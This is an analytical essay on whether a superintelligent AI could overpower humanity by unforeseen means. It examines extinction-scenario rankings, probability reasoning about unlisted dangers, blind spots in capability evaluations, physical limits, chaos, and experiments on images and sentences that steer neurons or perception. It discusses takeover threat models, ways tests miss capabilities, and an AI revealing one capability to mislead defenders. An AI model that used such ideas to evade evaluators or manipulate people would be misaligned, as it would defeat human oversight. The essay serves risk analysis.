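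This is a good reply to the argument as Hattiangadi put it. People often build machines without knowing what operations they will carry out. Deep Blue's programmers could not have told Kasparov which moves would beat him, but they knew how to write a program that searched for them. The letter to Roosevelt is a less convincing example, because by 1939 physicists had discovered that uranium nuclei could split and release neutrons, which could then split more nuclei. They couldn't yet build a bomb, but they could explain why one might work. Someone who warned of atomic bombs in early 1933 had much weaker evidence and should have been less confident. The lack of a known mechanism is a reason to lower the probability of a danger, but how much to lower it depends on other evidence.

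Hattiangadi was also asking how machines would become smarter than people, not how they would then defeat people. Even a complete answer to her question would leave open whether there are unforeseen weapons. Häggström's concern about trial and error applies to both questions. When an early aeroplane crashed, other inventors could learn from it and improve the design, but if the first misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

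### Walsh's ranking

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, challenged the idea of unforeseen methods more directly in September 2026. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he lists five scenarios, roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable. The least probable is "we'll never know", the view that people can no more imagine how a superintelligence would kill them than a family dog can imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh calls this an annoying catch-22. The other four, in order of increasing probability, are a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, bioweapons, nuclear war, and people destroying themselves after AI has wrecked their jobs, politics and relationships.

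A basic rule of probability counts against this order. If every case of one event is also a case of another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. A superintelligence that kills everyone with a virus is one case of a superintelligence that kills everyone somehow, so the vague claim must be at least as probable as the precise one. People break this rule easily because details make a story feel more believable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that professional forecasters thought a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was less likely than such a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

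Walsh can avoid the problem if "we'll never know" covers only methods that nobody has imagined. It then excludes viruses and bombs, so the rule allows it to be less likely than either. But this claim is much narrower than the one people usually defend with the dog comparison. They mean that we can't say which method a superintelligence would use, and that method might be one we know.

On either reading, Walsh needs a reason to put the unimagined methods last, and his is that superintelligence may still be some distance away. That would delay the paperclips just as much, and also his bioweapon scenario, in which a superintelligence makes the weapon. It gives him some reason to put social breakdown ahead of all three, since people could destroy their own societies with much weaker AI. But social breakdown is far from the most precise item on the list. It could happen in many ways, which may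 be one reason it seems so likely.

Walsh argues more convincingly elsewhere in the article that intelligence isn't the same as power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, and opponents would go to court or stand in front of the bulldozers. Such obstacles would slow down many plans that nobody has thought of yet, as well as the ones on his list. They would help least against a method that needed no permission and few visible preparations. The question in CNA's headline is therefore harder to answer than Walsh's ranking suggests.

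### Putting a number on the unlisted

People who reason with probabilities often deal with an incomplete list by adding a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. Giving the catch-all some of the probability is more honest than dividing the whole 100 per cent among the possibilities someone happened to think of. It also leaves room for a surprise, because in Bayesian reasoning, where people revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

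We can assign a probability to a catch-all hypothesis such as "the AI system is doing something else", but it is hard to update that probability from day to day. To update on evidence, a Bayesian has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This is reasonably clear for a specific hypothesis. If the system were secretly making a virus, for example, one might expect it to order DNA. But nobody can say what to expect if it were doing "something else", because that covers everything from harmless mischief to a weapon based on unknown science.

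Classifying catastrophes by who intended them, if anyone, can sometimes account for dangers nobody has thought of. A list of weapons will always be incomplete, but any event in which AI kills everyone is either unintended or intended by one or more states, other institutions, individuals or AI systems. These categories cover even events that nobody has imagined, but they provide almost no information about how to stop them.

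A different problem is how to revise probabilities once someone thinks of the missing possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the rule requires the probabilities of any two events a person already had in mind to keep the same ratio. Suppose investigators of a blackout give 60 per cent to equipment failure, 30 per cent to a storm and 10 per cent to sabotage. Then someone suggests a cause they had never considered, and they decide to give it 20 per cent. Under the rule, they must reduce the other figures to 48, 24 and 8 per cent, so that equipment failure remains twice as likely as a storm. The rule doesn't explain why the new cause should get 20 per cent, or how much they should have set aside for it before anyone suggested it.

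The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires even this much. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be at work. He suspects an affair. Then someone points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he hadn't considered. This should make him think an affair is less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though he had already considered both. Learning of a new possibility can change how old evidence should be interpreted. So people who learn of a new AI capability may have to reconsider the relative likelihood of the possibilities they already had in mind, rather than just add one to the list.

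*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a game theory paper, raises another possible objection, that someone who draws attention to a new possibility may have a motive for doing so. If an opponent chooses what the other side becomes aware of, treating the new possibility as innocent information may be a mistake. The paper's model avoids this problem by applying the rule only to possibilities that the newly informed party still cannot rule out. The concern would be serious in a conflict with an AI system, because the system might reveal one alarming capability to draw defenders away from another.

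In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 30 that unforeseen risks created by humans will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the following century. His estimates are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He points out that scientists in the 1930s, asked to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, would have missed most of the ones in his book. Ord presents his figures as rough personal judgments that could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the figure for unforeseen risks could be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

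Ord's estimate is a reason to spend something on general protections, such as food stores and communities that could survive on their own. It isn't evidence about whether an AI system would win a conflict by unforeseen means. An AI takeover using a weapon that nobody had imagined would belong under his figure for AI, which he doesn't divide by method.

Some critics think such estimates are of little use. Dubber and Lazar (2025), whom *On thinking about AI risks concretely* quotes with approval, complain that people mostly describe the risk of losing control of AI in vague terms. They think these descriptions show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't tell anyone what to do about it. That is largely true of the catch-all, though it can still support measures that don't depend on the method of attack, such as limiting what an AI system can reach.

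### How well experts have foreseen AI

Experts have a mixed record even on AI capabilities that they could name. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large prediction tournament on long-term risks. One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put the chance at about 9 per cent on average, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at about 2 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

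Others have expected too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after the five years had passed. Forecasts have erred in both directions, so we can't assume that every alarming forecast is exaggerated or that everything will come early.

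These forecasts were all about capabilities that people had already thought of. The tournament's participants all knew what a mathematics medal was and disagreed only about when a machine would win one. We can't directly infer from their errors how many capabilities nobody thought to ask about. But people who were wrong by several years about the medal probably shouldn't be confident that they have listed every other capability.

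Experts still disagree about the overall danger. In 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that, before 2050, advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparably serious and permanent loss of control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the chance at between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some thought that people know far too little to give a figure. It is reasonable to doubt that the risk can be estimated precisely, but governments and companies have to decide how cautious to be with or without a figure.

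### What tests can miss

Forecasts matter less if testers can discover what an AI system is able to do before anyone relies on it. AI companies run evaluations for this purpose, giving their systems tasks such as finding security flaws or manipulating people in a controlled setting. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that these tests set only a lower bound on what a system can do, because a system that fails a task might succeed if the testers asked in a different way or gave it better tools.

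In a test called CyberSecEval 2, the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data than its allotted memory can hold. A later project, Naptime, gave the unchanged model better software for the task. It then exploited 71 per cent of them at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Barnett and Thiergart say that when tests fail to find a capability, this is not strong evidence that the capability is absent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, and they perhaps overstate the case. If many skilled teams with good tools tried for months to find a capability and failed, that would be fairly strong evidence that the system they tested lacked it. It would be weaker evidence about the next version, or about the same system after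 more training.

The buffer overflows were also a known unknown, since the testers had chosen the right task but set it up badly. Testers can't set up a task that never occurred to them. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and might notice a biological danger that human experts had missed. Testers who don't know about the danger won't think to ask about it. More training can sometimes bring out an ability that a system has hidden or failed to use, but the trainers need examples of the ability, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

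Companies also look for early warnings, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to add protections when they find them. This works if the dangerous ability arrives noticeably later. But both might appear between one round of tests and the next, or a single improvement might produce them together. If the dangerous capability was unforeseen, testers also wouldn't know which weaker abilities to treat as warnings.

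Testers could reduce the blind spot by giving a system a broad goal and letting it choose the method. The evolutionary algorithm that turned its transistors into a radio surprised its designers this way, though nobody had tested it for building radios. Such tests would catch some unexpected methods, but only those that the test environment allowed and the testers could recognise. A system that discovered a way to influence people would have little chance to show it in a test that involved no people. And if its method relied on facts the testers didn't know, they might watch its first steps without recognising the danger.

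## What known physics rules out

Nobody can list every method an AI system might use, but physical laws can rule out some methods before anyone has thought of them. A patent examiner doesn't need to study a perpetual motion machine's gears to know it won't run. The same laws apply to a superintelligence, so we can dismiss some fears without knowing its plans.

### Limits that apply to every agent

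Energy can change form, but the total amount stays the same. To do anything physical, an AI system therefore needs energy from a source such as sunlight, fuel or uranium, and equipment to collect and deliver it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, no engine can turn all the heat it absorbs into useful work. An engine that takes in steam at 600°C and gives off waste heat at 20°C can convert at most 66 per cent, however well it is designed. Nothing can travel faster than light, including a signal, which needs about a fifteenth of a second to go halfway round the Earth and at least three minutes to reach Mars.

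Well-tested chemistry also implies that even a superintelligence could not find a chemical reagent that turns lead into gold. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, so the change requires removing three protons. Chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around nuclei, and removing protons takes about a million times as much energy per atom as a reaction involves. This rules out only chemical methods. At the Large Hadron Collider, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other sometimes lose three protons and become gold, in amounts far too small to see.

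The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon guarding a gate between two containers of gas. By watching the molecules and letting only the fast ones through in one direction, the demon would heat one container and cool the other without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Most physicists now think that the demon could watch the molecules, but that erasing its records would give off heat, which also limits how efficient computers can be. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, is therefore a little too strong in concluding that a superintelligence subject to the second law cannot measure and predict the motion of individual atoms.

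These limits are too loose to protect anyone. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 170,000 terawatts, and an AI system that captured 0.01 per cent of it would have nearly as much power as all of humanity uses. The limits do suggest that a superintelligence would need an energy source to fight a war, and that its power stations would be recognisable as power stations.

### Carroll's argument about everyday matter

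In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that today's laws of physics are very unlikely to be wrong about everyday matter in any important way, even though earlier laws were wrong. He claims that physicists already have the complete laws underlying ordinary objects, living things and technology. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for all but the strongest gravitational fields. Carroll doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, or that anyone understands dark matter. He says that knowing about particles is little help with psychology or economics.

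His argument depends on the Core Theory being an effective field theory, a kind of theory that comes with its own energy limit. Apart from changing quantities that physicists measure anyway, unknown particles and processes above that limit can have only tiny effects on what happens far below it. Older theories had no such limit. Only experiments could show where Newton's law of gravity would fail, for example. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, but it could equally have failed where gravity is very weak or for fast-moving objects.

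Accelerators have tested the Core Theory in collisions of up to about 100 billion electronvolts per particle. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts, and even fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen releases only about 18 million. Carroll's generous upper limit for the energies of everyday life is a billion electronvolts, a hundredth of the tested limit.

The theory could also be incomplete because an unknown particle acts on ordinary matter. But if a new particle can push an electron, the same interaction allows an electron and its antiparticle to annihilate and produce the new particle, so physicists would find signs of it in colliders. The Large Electron-Positron Collider measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays. The result implied 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008. Three kinds are known, so the measurement rules out another light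 particle that interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos barely interact with matter. Carroll estimates that only about one of the enormous number that pass through a person in a lifetime will hit an atom in the body.

Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would be too rare to matter. Experiments have ruled out new forces stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre, and the gravity between two people is far too weak for them to feel.

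*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, objects that leading thinkers in many periods could have made Carroll's claim. The ancient Greeks probably believed they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton. The comparison is a fair warning about confidence, but earlier thinkers had obvious gaps to explain. In 1890 nobody knew what kept the sun shining or why heated iron glows red before it glows white. Physicists today have no comparable puzzle about the basic behaviour of ordinary matter, and their theory indicates where it should stop working.

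The argument still depends on its assumptions, which include quantum mechanics and relativity. Carroll lists some ways it could fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain would produce it but a cantaloupe would not. The apparently random results of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern. Or the world might not be entirely physical. He thinks all of these possibilities need much better evidence than anyone has offered.

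An AI system could also leave the everyday range by building its own accelerator. Carroll doubts that this would lead to useful machines. The most recently discovered particle with a use in technology is arguably the pion, found in 1947. Undiscovered particles either take a multibillion-dollar accelerator to produce and vanish almost instantly, or interact too weakly to be of much use. So a surprise like the atomic bomb is much less likely to come from fundamental physics now.

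### Known laws and unknown machines

Even if Carroll is completely right, people could know every law that applies to a machine without knowing that the machine is possible. An air conditioner would surprise a tenth-century householder, although it needs no exotic particle or force. Even with the Core Theory's equations, the householder could not in practice have worked out what they imply for a compressed gas.

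Knowing the laws of physics doesn't always let physicists predict what a material will do. By 1930 they had the correct equations for electrons and nuclei in solids, but they could not solve them for so many interacting electrons, and nobody predicted that certain copper-containing ceramics would conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures well above the accepted limit. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered this in 1986, and physicists still disagree about why it happens.

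In *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers*, the physicist Frank Wilczek says that no one will ever be able to derive the mechanism of the cell cycle or the rhetoric of the Gettysburg Address from the laws of physics, even in principle. Cells work as they do partly because of accidents in evolutionary history, so biologists have to observe them. An AI system looking for a weakness in the human body or brain would also need observations, either its own or ones people had already made.

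Even when people know all the rules of a game, how much they have left to discover about playing it well can vary widely. In 2017 AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess from the rules alone and became far stronger than any human, yet it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. In Go, the new programs invaded corners early in ways that professionals had long considered bad, and the professionals then copied them. Heat engines, which engineers have studied for 200 years, may be more like chess. Neuroscience and protein design are much less explored, and could contain many surprises without violating the laws of physics.

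### Where Kent leaves room for new physics

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asks whether new fundamental physics could change humanity's future with AI. He supposes that people have perhaps 30 years left to steer research before AI takes over, and he agrees with Carroll that extending the theory of elementary particles is very unlikely to affect technology in that time. He also sees no plausible reason to expect a new energy source such as cold fusion, which could provide both cheap power and terrible radiation weapons.

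Kent sees more room for new physics in one of the loopholes on Carroll's list, quantum theory itself. He suspects that quantum theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain what happens during a measurement, nobody has shown that it applies to gravity, and it doesn't account for consciousness. A deeper theory might allow kinds of measurement that quantum theory forbids, and these might make computers more powerful.

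In the extreme case, a computer could solve any problem about as easily as it could check the answer. A timetable for a large school is easy to check, but finding one that suits everybody can be very hard. Computer scientists call this possibility P = NP, and most think it is false for ordinary computers. Some altered versions of quantum theory would in effect make it true, but only with almost infinitely precise control, which Kent thinks unlikely. He finds it less implausible that new physics would allow a computer significantly more powerful than a quantum computer, but still far from able to solve every problem as easily as check its answer.

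Kent gives a 10 per cent chance that measurements beyond quantum theory are possible, 4 per cent that they would make computing much more powerful in theory, and 1 per cent that they would do so in practice in the medium term. He also gives a 1 per cent chance to a second route in the medium term, through new laws connected with consciousness. He has bet another physicist, Renato Renner, that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Renner staked 100 cases of wine against Kent's one, so the bet favours Kent if the chance is above about 1 per cent.

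Kent thinks a 1 per cent chance of disaster can deserve serious attention, because people should multiply its probability by the harm it would do. He made this point around 2000, when some physicists worried that a collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. A safety assessment had put the chance below 2 in 100,000. With six billion people alive, that limit still allowed for an expected loss of about 120,000 lives. Counting future generations, Kent puts the figure very roughly at 10 trillion.

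Kent also recognises that this reasoning can be taken too far. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, multiplying it by the probability of receiving it seems to favour paying, however small that probability is. Kent argues that before acting on such a product, people need a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other dangers that might score as high. He says he lacks definitive answers, but thinks that research would probably be worthwhile even if his probabilities were a thousand times too high.

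The survey of other dangers is the most important of these conditions, because almost any hypothesis about the end of the world scores highly when considered alone. Kent acknowledges that his probabilities also depend on opinions about consciousness and quantum measurement that many physicists reject. He would prefer humans to discover the new physics while they can still shape AI, but it isn't obvious that an early discovery would help, because a much more powerful computer might also bring dangerous AI sooner. His paper supports a small chance of a surprise in computing and gives little reason to expect new weapons from fundamental physics.

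### What an empty sky suggests

The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence against some other surprises. Our galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, and ships travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years, yet nobody seems to have come. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox.

Faster-than-light travel would make it harder to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Suppose only one galaxy in a million ever produces a civilisation that can build starships. If those ships travelled at 1 per cent of the speed of light, even the nearest civilisation would probably be too far away to have reached us yet. But if they could cross the universe quickly, any of hundreds of thousands of civilisations could have arrived. The lack of any sign of them is therefore evidence against faster-than-light travel, and against any other technology whose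 users would be noticeable across great distances.

The absence of visible alien technology is weak evidence about what technology is possible, because we may be the only technological civilisation in the observable universe, or the others may prefer not to spread through space. It is no evidence at all about inventions that affect only one planet, since a civilisation could have perfected mental exploits a billion years ago without leaving any trace our telescopes could detect.

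### Why better measurement buys little foresight

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every object and every force acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent would fall far short of this. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Any measurement contains some error, so predictions eventually become useless, even with the right equations and a perfect computer.

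Heninger (2023) considers a pinball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are curved, a ball that hits one slightly to the left of its intended spot bounces off at a slightly different angle, and it drifts further from its intended path on the way to the next disk. The error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom is then 2.4 centimetres, enough to miss the next disk completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

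When errors grow exponentially, even much more precise measurements extend a forecast only a little. If an error starts at size d and grows as exp(t/T), where T is the time it takes to become about 2.7 times larger, it reaches an unacceptable size D after a time T × ln(D/d). Making the first measurement a million times more precise adds T × ln(1,000,000), or about 14T, and another millionfold improvement adds the same amount. For a system with a T of one day, each such improvement would extend the forecast by about two weeks. In Heninger's pinball, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom raises that to about twelve.

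The weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Averages are often easier to predict than particular events. We can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

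### Steering instead of predicting

In the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger's post on the forum LessWrong, critics pointed out that professional players can reportedly go for days without losing a ball. Heninger had already noted that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. He took this to show that chaos limits skill, since players have to avoid it. One critic concluded instead that an agent that can avoid or control the chaos doesn't need to predict it. A player who cared only about the score could also open the machine or move the ball with a magnet.

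*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also show that humans can't achieve much, since we plan in the same chaotic world. To show that a superintelligence would do little better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. The post also gives an example of control without prediction. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough makes it stand upright.

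Steering is much easier because each correction limits how far an error can grow. By Heninger's own numbers, an error can grow fivefold with each bounce, so a player who can nudge the ball after every bounce only has to aim to within 4 millimetres to hit a disk 2 centimetres in radius. A player who can nudge it only after every sixth bounce has to aim to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, and one who has to wait for twelve bounces needs better than atomic precision. Quick reactions can therefore replace both foresight and exact measurement. In fusion reactors, a control system likewise keeps adjusting the magnetic fields that hold a hot, unstable gas in place.

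The same numbers also show that the player can steer the ball only by continuing to see and touch it. AI Impacts says that controlling a chaotic system requires corrections that act on the source of the errors and arrive faster than the errors grow. The pendulum falls if the shaking stops, and a fusion reactor can lose its hot gas within milliseconds if its controls fail. Opponents make control harder because they can push back, and someone on the spot may react faster than a cleverer agent far away.

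Chaos therefore counts most strongly against scenarios in which an AI system makes one perfectly calculated move, such as sending an email that brings down a government three years later through a long chain of accidents. It is a much weaker objection to plans that work however the details turn out, just as an arsonist can burn down a house without predicting the path of any flame. Other plans fall between these because they need constant correction, perhaps including any attempt to control a person closely for a long time. Such a plan would require the AI system to have sensors, communications and some way to act, and the system would lose control if people cut these off in time.

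## Images and sounds that bypass a person's judgment

In the strongest form of mental exploit, a brief image or sound makes a person believe or do something the attacker has chosen. For instance, a guard might glance at a screen and then unlock a door without being given any reason to. An AI system with such an exploit could avoid the constant observation and correction that controlling a person closely for a long time would take.

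No published experiment comes close to showing that an image or sound can bypass a person's judgment. Scientists have found several weaker effects that are easy to confuse with this. An illusion makes people see something false, but often without making them believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. That person would still use the measurements to cut a plank to the right length. A distraction draws attention away from one thing without determining what the person does next. A seizure can stop someone from acting, but an attacker can't use it to make them do anything in particular. A small bias in perception makes people give one answer slightly more often than another.

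Some animals are vulnerable to something closer to the strong form. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with a type of brown beer bottle, apparently because its colour and dimpled glass resemble a very large female. Herring gull chicks peck at a painted stick as they would peck at a parent's bill for food. So a simple signal can trigger a whole action. But these responses had already evolved, and nobody could use a bottle to make a beetle do something else. Humans also have reflexes, such as flinching at a loud bang, but none that would make a person carry out a task such as unlocking a door.

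### The Pokémon broadcast

In December 1997, a few seconds of flashing images in an episode of the cartoon Pokémon set off seizures in viewers across Japan. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, a study of Chinese children with the condition, puts the number of children affected at 685. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, it was the first seizure for 76 per cent of those affected. Most of them therefore had no reason to think that television could harm them.

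Flashing lights or certain patterns reliably trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* repeats a commonly cited estimate that 1 person in 4,000 has the condition. Between 0.3 and 8 per cent of people may show an abnormal brain response when doctors test them with flashing light, but many of them never have a seizure. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, and is 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males. A programme with 4 million viewers would reach about 1,000 people with photosensitive epilepsy if its audience were typical of the population, and probably more if it were a children's cartoon.

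The broadcast shows that ordinary screens can carry a signal that harms some viewers before they can judge it. However, the harm was an illness, and the programme's makers did not know they were causing it.

It also shows why the share of susceptible people matters. Suppose a true mental exploit worked on 1 person in 4,000. It would almost certainly fail against a particular official, and the chance that a control room with 20 staff included anyone susceptible would be only about 0.5 per cent. But about two million of the world's eight billion people would be susceptible, so an attacker who needed a helper, and didn't care who it was, could find plenty.

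Japan and Britain quickly wrote rules for broadcasters, which later spread to other countries. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* (2025) notes that seizures attributed to television then became less common in Japan. It also describes two children whose seizures came from novelty pens with flashing lights, which television rules don't cover. Regulators could act in 1997 because hundreds of families went to hospital on the same evening and gave the same account. A signal that only slightly changed people's opinions would not have produced such evidence.

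### Driving neurons in monkeys

Computer models of the brain offer a more deliberate way to look for signals. An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs also predict fairly well how neurons in a monkey's visual system will respond to a picture. A researcher can therefore use such a network to search for a picture that should make a chosen neuron fire strongly.

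In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) synthesized images to control neural activity in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. The images drove the chosen sites, each a small group of neurons near an electrode, to higher activity than natural images produce. The researchers could also control sites fairly independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) extends the approach by searching for both the images that excite a neuron most and those that excite it least.

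The same laboratory later studied the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that recognises objects. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on three monkeys. On the first day, the researchers showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs, twice each, while electrodes recorded from about ten sites. Overnight they fitted a network to those recordings and used it to alter new photographs slightly. On the second day they tested whether the altered photographs changed the neurons' activity as planned.

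The changed photographs often had the intended effect. At one site the unchanged photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes (electrical pulses) per second, and the changed versions averaged 514. When the team aimed for patterns across ten sites, the average shift in the intended direction was about two-thirds of the neurons' normal range and roughly two and a half times the size of the unwanted side effects. In one demonstration, the neurons' activity formed a recognisable MIT logo when plotted as a chart. The changes to the photographs were almost invisible.

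The result is more worrying because an attacker could hide such changes in an ordinary video. But it is also less worrying, because if a picture can push neurons far outside their usual range and still look the same, neural activity may be a poor guide to what the viewer experiences. Gaziv and colleagues did not test what the monkeys saw, but they suggest that many states of this brain region may correspond to similar perceptions.

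### Sentences for the language network

Similar methods work on people, using words instead of pictures. For *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The scanner measured blood oxygen in the language network, a set of brain areas that become active when people understand or produce language. The researchers trained a model to predict this activity from the internal workings of GPT2-XL, an early language model, then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 that should raise activity most and the 250 that should raise it least.

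Three new people read these sentences, mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original set, the response was 85.7 per cent higher for the sentences meant to raise it and 97.5 per cent lower for those meant to suppress it. In another experiment, four more people read the sentences grouped by type, and the rise was only 12.9 per cent and the fall 56.6 per cent. The direction was the same both times, but seven people are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

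The sentence "Turin loves me not, nor will" strongly activated the language network, while "We were sitting on the couch" produced little response. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, with strange sentences apparently producing more activity than dull ones. Reading such a sentence doesn't force anyone to believe or do anything. The participants read silently, but the same network also processes speech, so spoken sentences might have similar effects.

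### Changing what people see

Experiments that test what people say they see come closer to showing control over a person than experiments that measure neurons. Many of them use adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make a machine mislabel them. Slight changes to a photograph of an elephant can make a neural network label it a clock with high confidence, while a person still sees an elephant.

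People may share some of the mistakes machines make on images that fool them, though researchers disagree about how much. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess the machine's answer to such images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. They found that some of it came from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and that it fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

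Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used much subtler changes and stricter comparisons in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between two labels. They made more mistakes when the alteration pointed towards the wrong label than when the researchers turned the same alteration upside down. The difference was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points.

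Three larger experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, had no time limit. Participants compared two altered versions of one photograph and said, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. If the changes had no effect, half of their choices should have been the version that the computer had made more catlike. With the smallest changes, which moved each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, participants in one experiment chose as predicted on 52 per cent of trials. A neural network not used to make the images did so on 85.3 per cent.

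This effect is real but tiny, and it appears only when people have little other basis for a choice. When participants had to name what was in a picture, they made few errors even with changes eight times as large. Veerabadran and colleagues still worry that a weak effect could matter across a whole population. For instance, if someone made a politician's photograph look slightly more trustworthy, a shift of 2 points could decide a close election. But most voters already have views about politicians, whereas participants choosing the more catlike omelette had no prior opinion and their choice had no consequences.

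*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much stronger effects. The researchers used networks trained on adversarial images until they became hard to fool. Changing such a network's answer requires alterations that also look meaningful to people. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

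Alterations meant only to disguise the original animal changed about 90 per cent of answers. When the alterations were meant to make people see one particular other animal, they chose that animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference to how well the disguises worked. The alterations were fairly small, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, and random noise of the same size does not normally change what people see. Alterations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

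This result is the strongest evidence here that a computer can choose what a person will perceive. The method required no brain recordings and no data from the participants. But it works by adding features of the new animal, so a person who reports a cat is partly reporting what is now in the picture. An artist who paints faint whiskers on a dog does something similar, if less efficiently. The participants also saw the animals without context, which can help people question what they see. For example, a guard who briefly mistook a stranger's face for a colleague's would still know whether the colleague was on holiday, and could use that to catch the mistake.

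### From a response to an action

Changing a response, as these experiments did, is far from controlling which action a subject takes. In the monkey experiments, the researchers controlled behaviour in the ordinary way, by giving the animals water when they kept their eyes on a dot. The pictures controlled only the activity of neurons at about ten sites, in a region with roughly 10 million neurons. Even a complete map of that region would describe only what a monkey recognises and would leave out what it decides to do.

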